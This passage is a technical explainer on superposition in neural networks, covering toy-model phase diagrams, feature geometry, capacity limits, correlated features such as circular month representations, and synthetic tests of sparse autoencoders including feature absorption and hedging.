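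The first is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The output for the second feature is then a constant, and the best constant is its average value, p/2. The average of x² is p/3, since an active feature has an average square of 1/3. The cost is therefore the feature's variance:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The second is W = [1, −1] with no bias, which stores the features in opposite directions. The activation is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too small by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller feature is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, t. The smaller of two uniform values has density 2(1 − t), so the average of t² is

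∫ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

with the integral running from 0 to 1. There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the total cost is p²/3. Sharing wins when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7

| Density p | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

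When each feature is active with probability p, making two features share a dimension causes about a ninth as much error as dropping one of them at p = 0.1, and four times as much at p = 1. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, while a shared dimension causes one only when both features are active. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use this difference to show that some superposition always gives lower error than none when features are rare and independent. If a model represents m features at right angles, adding another opposite any one of them removes error proportional to p and introduces error proportional to p², so total error falls when p is small enough.

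The two-feature case also shows that a poor score from a linear classifier doesn't mean a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues point out that no linear readout of a shared dimension can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Their features were either on or off, but the limit also holds for the uniform values used here. At p = 0.1, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variance.

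### The phase diagram

Now suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Each feature contributes half of the sharing cost, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. The alternative is to drop whichever feature is less important. Comparing the two shows that sharing wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I) if I ≤ 1, or p < 4/(5 + 2I) if I ≥ 1

| Importance of the second feature | Sharing wins below | Above that density, the second feature is |
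|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p = 0.16 | dropped |
| 0.5 | p = 0.44 | dropped |
| 1 | p = 0.57 | tied with the first |
| 2 | p = 0.44 | stored alone |
| 10 | p = 0.16 | stored alone |

A graph of these boundaries has three regions: one where the second feature is dropped, one where it shares the dimension, and one where it has the dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase diagram, after the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. They also made one experimentally by varying the importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same three regions.

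The transition is abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve. The best arrangement changes where two curves cross, so the weights jump while the loss stays continuous. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses "phase change" for any such jump. Physicists usually reserve the term for systems in the limit of infinite size.

Elhage and colleagues drew a second diagram for three features in two dimensions. Here features can share a dimension in two ways, and both occur. The extra feature can form an opposite pair with one of the others, or the other two can form a pair and leave the extra feature a dimension of its own.

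The boundary at 4/7 is exact for the two sets of weights above, but a trained network can use others. Lengthening the two opposite directions slightly reduces the loss from sharing and moves the boundary to about 0.58. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that the best weights can change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. He also found an arrangement the authors had not expected, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and the network outputs a blend of the two features.

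This "confused feature" arrangement appears when both features are important and often active. When they are equally important, blending them gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature in a network with a bias. Without a bias, the output for a dropped feature is stuck at zero and the loss rises to p/3, so blending is better. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions, so the general trade-off between benefit and interference is more robust than the position of any boundary.

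### Feature dimensionality and the polytopes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped one has length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing m by this sum gives roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. As sparsity increased, this ratio stayed at 1 and then at 1/2 over wide ranges, rather than falling smoothly.

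The value 1/2 comes from opposite pairs, which fit two features into each dimension. These pairs probably have an advantage because a space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions without a positive overlap between any two, and m pairs at right angles to one another reach that limit. With 30 dimensions, the network can store 60 features this way, and the ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active. Storing more features requires positive overlaps, which only a negative bias can remove.

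An average can hide differences between features, so the authors also defined a dimensionality for each one:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

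When the authors plotted D_i for every feature, the points clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps between directions | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | several values | 3/8 |

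These shapes are polytopes, the general name for polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Several are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find the arrangement of electrons on a sphere that minimises their energy. The resemblance arises because, if a fixed number of features have directions of length 1 and there are no biases, minimising L₁ means spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

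A 30-dimensional network can contain three-dimensional shapes because it splits its space into smaller blocks at right angles to one another. Features in different blocks don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangular bipyramid, with an average dimensionality of 3/5. The bipyramid consists of a triangle in one plane and a pair of features pointing in opposite directions at right angles to that plane, so the plot shows points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than at 3/5.

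The authors noticed that the dimensionalities add up to about m when the features are efficiently packed. Shi and colleagues explain that the sum can't exceed m. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study the matrix F = WWᵀ, which stays the same if you renumber the features. They prove that when the sum reaches m, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of F, a subspace that F stretches by one common factor. The features in each eigenspace are evenly spread, and the possible arrangements include all the shapes in the table.

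Their example places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle on one plane, and "heads" and "tails" in opposite directions along a third axis. F multiplies vectors in the plane by 3/2 and vectors along the axis by 2. When the feature directions have length 1, their dimensionalities are the reciprocals of these factors, 2/3 and 1/2. This turns a pattern observed in a plot into a theorem, but it doesn't predict which of the permitted arrangements training will produce.

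The regular shapes also depend on the features being interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features in two dimensions at a density of 0.05, which produced a regular pentagon. They then changed the density of one feature. When that feature was active more often, the other four moved away from it. When it was active less often, they moved closer, until the four formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Correlations between features distort the shapes further.

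During training, individual features also jumped from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Networks this small are hard to train. With a two-dimensional activation, the authors had to fit each network several times and keep the best result. This precaution matters because an under-trained network can be mistaken for one in superposition.

### What the model idealises

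The simplifications are worth listing separately, because each could fail in a trained network without the others failing.

- The features are known, and each is stored along one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is true here by construction.
- Features switch on independently. In text, many of them occur together.
- All features have the same sparsity, and in the geometry experiments the same importance.
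- Feature values are never negative. If they could be, an activation of −1 in an opposite pair might mean that the second feature is 1 or that the first is −1.
- The weights are tied, so the direction that stores a feature must also read it. Shi and colleagues calculate what this costs a linear readout of evenly spread directions of length 1, when the features have equal variance and average zero. Its error is n/m times that of the best untied readout, or about 13 times if all 400 features share 30 dimensions.
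- The loss is average squared error, so mistakes on rare combinations of features hardly count. A language model's training instead penalises poor predictions of the next token.
- There is one compressed layer, and no nonlinearity acts on it. Its axes are therefore arbitrary, and the basic model can't show what individual neurons respond to.
- The task is to reproduce the input. A language model has to compute new features from old ones, and it can discard whatever later layers don't need.
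- The supply of training data is unlimited, so the network never has to generalise from a small sample.

Elhage and colleagues themselves relaxed the assumption about neurons by applying a ReLU to the hidden activation as well, which gives it a privileged basis. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons, a thousand for each sparsity level, and examined the one with the lowest loss at each level. At low sparsity, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity increased, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks had both types.

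"Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges a weakness in this version. The extra ReLU doesn't help with the task, so training produces networks that avoid its effect. If the hidden layer has biases, for example, training makes them all positive and the neurons then behave linearly. The paper therefore goes on to study a network that computes absolute values, a task that needs the nonlinearity.

### What the authors expected to generalise

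Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that have one meaning and neurons that have several. They were less sure about a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause large errors. As superposition formed in their toy model, adversarial attacks became more than three times as effective, and their effectiveness closely tracked the number of features per dimension. An attacker can exploit the overlap between feature directions by slightly changing many features that all interfere with the same target.

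"Toy Models of Superposition" expresses much more doubt about the geometry and the learning dynamics. It describes the polytopes as almost "too elegant to be true" and raises the suspicion that they are at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Later work supports that suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

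Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated many of the basic results, so the findings are unlikely to come from a bug. But the replications used the same kind of network, so they don't show how far the results extend. On that question, "Toy Models of Superposition" relies on the toy model's consistency with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons, which is weak evidence because such neurons can have other causes.

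### How many features fit

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, but the number of features a network can store also depends on how many are active at once. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements, shows that m must be at least of the order of k log(n/k) to recover any list of n features with at most k active.

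If the number of active features k stays fixed, the total number of features n can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions m. In the toy model, however, the density p (the probability that a feature is active) is fixed, so k grows in proportion to n. Elhage and colleagues note that n can then grow only in proportion to m. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, which is about 4 at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

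Guo and colleagues studied how trained networks approach this limit, using the same model with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on average. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The number stored always exceeded m and grew as the network widened. Above a critical width on the order of k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features, the network stored all of them. This transition is continuous, unlike the jump in the two-feature case. Dropped features cause most of the loss below the critical width, and the loss falls slowly as m increases. Once the network is wide enough to store every feature, most of the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m.

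Their theory models interference as random noise and leaves out the polytopes, yet it predicts the loss of the trained networks well. At this scale, the exact shapes seem to have little effect on performance. The study also drops the assumption of equal sparsity. When some features are active more often than others, the frequent ones take up more of the space and the rare ones are stored last. The critical width then rises, but the loss falls. The networks still have one layer and tied weights, and they are still trained on reconstruction.

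The limit from compressed sensing assumes a readout that searches for the sparsest list of features consistent with the activation. The next layer of a network begins with a weighted sum, which is much more restricted. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a network stores features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them. They find that a layer needs a width of roughly k² log n for one linear map to recover all n features within a fixed error ε, for every input with at most k active features. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times the width, while squaring the number of available features only doubles it.

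The upper limit comes from choosing directions at random in a space wide enough that every overlap is below ε/k. At most k active features can interfere with any reading, so the total interference stays below ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√m, where m is the width, so making them k times smaller takes k² times the width. The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better, even with untied weights. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't change the rate of growth either. In the two-feature case, the ReLU allowed one dimension to hold two features instead of one, which is only a constant-factor improvement.

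This is a worst-case guarantee, and a network may never encounter the worst combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features, chooses the directions at random, and requires only that the readout succeed with high probability. A width of about k log n is then enough. For a million features, ten of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to guarantee every combination. By Vompa's formula, about 1,500 are enough for a failure rate of at most 1% if there is no noise. Vompa also allows for noise in the activations, which the original model leaves out, but the tolerable amount shrinks slowly as the number of features grows.

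| Result | Readout | What has to succeed | Width needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | search for a sparse solution | every input with k active features | k log(n/k) |
| Garg and colleagues | one linear map | every input with k active features | about k² log n |
| Vompa | one linear map | most random choices of directions, for a given set of k features | k log n |
| Guo and colleagues | trained ReLU network with tied weights | storage of every feature at the lowest average error | k log(n/k), for k active on average |

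All four results assume that features combine linearly, and the two on linear readout involve no training. They establish what a layer of a given width could hold, so they can rule out some claims about a language model but can't show how many features it has.

Garg and colleagues' result also changes what counts as a feature's direction. Suppose two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), which overlap by 1/2. Reading them with (1, −1/√3) and (0, 2/√3) recovers both exactly, because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. Garg and colleagues show that all the storage directions can even be nearly parallel, and each almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it, while every feature remains readable. A model with tied weights can't show this because it uses the same direction to store and read each feature. In a sparse autoencoder,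 the encoder and decoder usually have different weights for the same latent, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's true direction. Both may be right if storing and reading can use different directions.

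## What changes when features are correlated

In most of the 2022 experiments, features switch on independently of one another, but in real text they don't. For example, an article that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. This matters because the harm done when two features' directions overlap depends on how often the features are active together.

### Correlated pairs in the 2022 model

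Elhage and colleagues tried two kinds of dependent data. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, though their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere with one another, especially negatively. Negative interference adds little error because the ReLU removes negative outputs.

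When the network had enough dimensions, it represented correlated features in directions at right angles to each other. With fewer dimensions, it placed the directions close together, so that the interference between them was positive. With fewer still, it merged the features into their first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. For a pair a and b, this means keeping (a + b)/√2 and dropping (a − b)/√2.

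One experiment used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As density increased, the members of each pair gradually merged, until the network did the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are in some sense complementary, with stronger correlation favouring PCA and greater sparsity favouring superposition.

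The 2022 paper already found that positive interference between correlated features is better than negative interference. But a merged pair is a poor example of this, because the network can no longer distinguish feature a from feature b. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the data, in which every principal component carries a significant share of the variance.

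In the example with the three pairs, each feature has a variance of about p/3 at low density p, and the two members of a pair have a covariance of about p/4. The component (a + b)/√2 therefore has a variance of about 7p/12, and (a − b)/√2 has a variance of about p/12. Across the three pairs, this gives three equally large components and three smaller ones, which hold all the information distinguishing a feature from its partner. A two-dimensional linear summary must lose at least one of the large components and all the small ones. Showing a useful effect of interference requires data with many features that share a few components but occupy different positions along them.

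### A toy model fed with words

Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 autoencoder but replaced its synthetic input with text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing very common words and prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and feature i is 1 if word i appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. This representation, called a bag of words, ignores word order. The training set had about 1.6 million samples.

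The experimenters still know every feature, as in 2022, but the correlations now come from real writing.

### How interference can carry signal

Multiplying out the network's two steps gives its output for feature i:

x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + J_i + b_i), where J_i = Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j

and the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the signal, which comes from the feature itself. J_i is the interference. If features are independent, J_i contains no information about x_i and is only noise to filter out, as in the 2022 model.

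Two features that always have the same value x can be stored in one dimension without error, using W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Each output is x/2 from the feature itself plus x/2 from its partner, which equals x. The opposite pair W = [1, −1], which works well for sparse independent features, would always output zero here.

The general case is easiest to see without the ReLU. Subtract each feature's average, which the bias can handle. The best linear autoencoder then projects the data onto its first m principal components. If ε_i = x_i − x′_i is the error that remains, rearranging the formula for the output gives

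J_i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

Now suppose the data's covariance matrix has rank m or less, meaning the data vary in at most m independent directions. The projection then loses nothing, so ε_i is zero and the interference supplies the part of x_i that the signal leaves out. For example, if twelve features vary together in a two-dimensional plane and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, ‖W_i‖² is 1/6, and five sixths of each feature's value comes from the other eleven.

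In the 2022 experiments, a linear network with m hidden dimensions could keep only m features. That result depended on the features being independent. Correlated features can outnumber the dimensions and still be recoverable without a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition when the features' directions overlap but a linear readout can recover them to within a chosen error. In nonlinear superposition, only a nonlinear readout can do so. Shi and colleagues adopt both definitions in their survey. The first definition uses the word "superposition" rather loosely. Data of rank m contain only m linearly independent quantities, however many features we name, so linear superposition could equally be described as ordinary compression of redundant data.

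Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains. This error can make a word's output positive when the word is absent, so the network still needs the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress these false positives. The two mechanisms can therefore operate in the same network, even on the same feature.

### Why weight decay favours projection

The two solutions also differ in the size of their weights. A network that stores all n features by filtering needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about n. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the sum for filtering every word would be about ten times the sum for projection.

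Weight decay, which is common in language model training, penalises squared weights and so favours projection. This preference is stronger when the bottleneck is tight, with m much smaller than n.

This argument compares two idealised solutions and doesn't prove which one training will find. A network that filters can also reduce its weights by dropping features, and projection works well only if most of the variance lies in a few components. But the argument doesn't seem to depend on tied weights. If the encoder and decoder have separate directions for a feature, their dot product must still be about 1 to preserve the signal, so their squared lengths add up to at least about 2. The minimum sum of squared weights is then about 2n for filtering and 2m for projection, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

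### Twelve artificial months

To see both solutions in one setting, Prieto and colleagues generated data for twelve features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. Each sample starts from a random month, with a little noise added. Each feature then switches on with a probability that falls with its distance from that month. At the default settings in the paper's appendix, the probability is about 0.95 for the month itself, 0.91 for its neighbours and 0.001 for the opposite month.

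They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU at different widths.

| Width m | Without a ReLU | With a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| below 6 | first m principal components, with the features in a circle | much the same |
| 6 to 10 | first m principal components | opposite pairs |
| 12 | every feature at right angles | every feature at right angles |

The change at m = 6 makes sense because six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features in opposite pairs. With fewer, the ReLU network can't place every feature in such a pair, and projecting onto the shared circle works better. Tests with features arranged on a sphere and on a figure of eight showed a similar pattern, with the two networks matching at widths of 2 and 3 and diverging at larger ones.

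These features are much denser than most of those in the 2022 experiments. Given the probabilities above, about four of the twelve are active in an average sample, and density was already known to favour PCA. The experiment shows that a ReLU network can switch from one solution to the other as it widens, but the width at which it switches probably depends on the settings.

### What happened with real words

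In WikiText, January appears more often with February and December than with August. PCA on the month features alone places them in order around a circle. A 1,000-dimensional ReLU network learned directions for the months that form the same circle. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear readout recovered the month features with an explained variance of 0.98.

The vectors for seasonal words point towards those of the months in which the words tend to occur. "Christmas" gets an output of only 0.2 when it appears alone, but when "December" also appears, interference raises that output towards its correct value of 1. If all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, so the output for "Christmas" stays low in a passage that only lists the months.

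The words associated with the Beatles are a more extreme case. The explained variance for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames is above 0.5 on ordinary samples but close to zero when each word is presented alone. Interference improved the output in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". A natural way to examine a toy model is to switch on one feature at a time, and someone who tested this network that way would probably conclude that it had not stored these words.

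Related words also cluster together. Prieto and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the learned directions and found groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 restored them, as the argument about weights predicts. Within a region of science words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had their own smaller clusters. Researchers have also found that related features cluster together in language models, which is hard to explain if every overlap is harmful.

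But clusters appear even among words that the network reconstructs badly, with an explained variance below 0.3. The network has learned roughly where to place such a word from the words it appears with, without learning to detect the word itself. A map that groups related features together is therefore weak evidence that a network represents each one accurately.

Linear superposition was also less common than non-linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, using a lenient threshold of 0.5 for explained variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The balance depends partly on how much text goes into each sample. Larger samples have more active features, and fewer principal components are needed to explain 95% of their variance. A linear readout then accounts for more of what the network does. The choice of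 20 lines or paragraphs therefore affects how much constructive interference can be found.

I think the study establishes that interference isn't always noise, since one clear case is enough to show it. It is weaker evidence about how common constructive interference is in language models. The main networks keep the 2022 model's tied weights and reconstruction task, and every feature is the presence of a word, whereas a language model probably represents much more than which words have appeared. Prieto and colleagues did find clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which is close to the original task. They also acknowledge that they lack a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature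 that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

### Two ways to get a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do calendar arithmetic. The circles may therefore exist because they are useful for computation, but the bag-of-words network also has a circle of months and does no arithmetic.

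Prieto and colleagues accept that circles can arise in either way, and distinguish two types of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "January", is there. Any pattern among such features comes from how often they occur together. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle, plotting the two against each other gives a circle even if no inputs are correlated.

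Value coding appeared in networks trained on two tasks in which each pair of inputs appears only once, so there are no correlations to learn from. One task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The other was to give the direction of one American city from another as one of eight compass points. The first network represented sines and cosines, and the second represented the cities' coordinates. A linear probe could read these coordinates for cities it had not been fitted to, with an explained variance of 0.98.

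| Accuracy | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 98% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93% | 94% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22% | 3% |

The distinction matters for the linear representation hypothesis, under which a longer vector means a stronger feature. Doubling a vector for "January" might mean more January, but doubling a cosine gives either a different cosine or a number outside the cosine's range. A circle of presence-coding features is compatible with the hypothesis because each month still has a single direction.

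### Where the circle of months comes from

Evidence that word statistics are enough to produce the circle also comes from a simpler type of model. Word embedding models such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two months appear together, relative to their overall frequencies, depends only on the time between them. They prove that the embedding of month k, measured along its principal components, then has the form

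a₁cos(2πk/12), a₁sin(2πk/12), a₂cos(4πk/12), a₂sin(4πk/12), …

The first two numbers place the months on a circle. The later ones add ripples that repeat two or more times a year and are usually smaller. These predictions match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal and carry enough information to put the months back in order. Similarly, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

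But the two accounts differ for wide networks. The bag-of-words network only has to reproduce the words, so its circle disappears once there are enough dimensions to give each month its own. A word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics themselves, so its circle remains however many dimensions it has. A circle in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model is short of dimensions, or that a shortage has put the months in superposition.

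Other models extend the statistical account beyond circles. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that words closer together in a tree of categories occur together more often. They prove that the main directions of variation then separate the broad branches before the narrow ones. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Google's small language model Gemma 2B. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalise the result for months to other symmetries. They predicted how the embeddings of the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales would be arranged. The predicted and actual embeddings had an average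 cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Whether language models use the circle

Even if a circle comes from word statistics, a model could still use it for arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model has a circle of months, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle.

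The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The same 28 neurons did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They represented the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. These circles look like value-coding features, so one model may well contain both types of circle.

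In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points between weekdays on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. If so, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at a constant speed. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps.

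Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted the activation around the circle by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Moving the activation along the circle towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

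If each feature encodes whether a particular day is present, and the features' positions reflect how often the days occur together, we would expect seven separate states arranged in a circle. The experiments don't directly test whether the weekday circle arose this way, but they are evidence against the idea that it stores a continuous value.

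## Feature extraction tested on synthetic activations

Researchers can generate activations from features they choose, controlling how those features overlap and correlate, and then check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds them. SAEs often do poorly on such tests, and can miss most of the features even when they reconstruct the activations well. Some of their errors are simple enough to work out by hand.

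### How the tests work

The experimenter picks a set of feature directions, f₁, f₂ and so on, and decides how often and how strongly each feature is active. An SAE then trains on the resulting activations without access to the directions. The usual score for a feature is its cosine similarity to the nearest of the SAE's decoder directions, d₁, d₂ and so on:

recovery(f_i) = max_j cos(f_i, d_j)

A score of 1 means that some latent points exactly along the feature. The score expected by chance is above zero, because a large set of random directions always includes one fairly close to the feature. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, a feature's best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

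Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs this way in 2022, before they became a standard tool for language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues credit them with the recovery score and note that early synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for language models now often have at least 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions.

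The recovery score covers only the decoder. A latent can have the right direction and still be active at the wrong times, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure both. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each latent with a different feature and average the absolute cosine similarities between their directions. To score the timing, they treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1.

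### Feature absorption

Suppose one feature is active whenever a text mentions a dog, and another only when the dog is a golden retriever. The second feature is called the child of the first, its parent, because it never occurs without it. Both features have strength 1, and their directions, u for dog and v for golden retriever, are at right angles. The activation is then u for an ordinary dog and u + v for a golden retriever.

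A correct SAE has one latent with decoder direction u and another with direction v. But consider an SAE that keeps u for the first latent and gives the second the direction (u + v)/√2, with this encoder:

z₁ = ReLU(h · u − h · v)

z₂ = √2 ReLU(h · v)

| Input | Activation | Correct latents | Sum | Absorbing latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | u | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Golden retriever | u + v | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

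Both SAEs reconstruct both activations perfectly. The second uses one active latent for a golden retriever instead of two and has a lower L1 penalty, so the training objective favours it over the correct one. A TopK SAE, which has a fixed number of active latents, can use the freed slot for another feature and improve its reconstruction. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the child feature's latent has absorbed the parent feature.

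The first latent now looks like a dog detector, but it doesn't activate on golden retrievers. If three in ten dogs are golden retrievers, its recall is 70%. The decoder score misses this error because the latent's decoder direction is exactly right. The second latent's cosine similarity to v is only 0.71, which the timing score misses because the latent is active at exactly the right times.

Researchers have found absorption in SAEs trained on language models too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) notes that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

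### Hedging and the wrong number of active latents

Another error, feature hedging, arises when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B. Their directions, a and b, are at right angles, and both features have strength 1. Let q be the probability that B is active when A is active, and r the probability that B is active when A is not. The decoder's constant offset can add the average amount r of b to every reconstruction. When A is active, the best amount to add is q, so the squared error is lowest if the latent for A has the decoder direction

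a + (q − r)b

If the features are independent, q equals r and the direction is correct. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the direction is a + 0.4b, which has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to a. On inputs where A is active, this mixture cuts the error due to B from 0.41 to 0.25, so the latent gives a better reconstruction by mixing the two features than by matching A alone.

Limiting how many latents can be active can have a similar effect even if the SAE is wide enough. If 20 features are active but only 10 latents can be, a latent reconstructs more of the activation by including part of the other features that usually occur with its own.

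Setting the limit too high also causes problems. Bal trained a toy network of the 2022 kind to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network stored 22 of them, and on average only about one of those was active per input. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a stored feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more to it.

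| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Of the four SAEs, the one with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have selected the worst one. Any eight independent directions can describe a point in eight dimensions, so an SAE with nine or thirteen active latents can reconstruct the activations in many ways unrelated to the features.

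In the same test, an SAE with an L1 penalty and about four active latents recovered 77% of the features. Bal also measured how much the penalty lowers the latents' values by refitting them without the penalty while keeping the same latents active. The values rose by 22.5% on average. The same procedure left the TopK SAE's average unchanged.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

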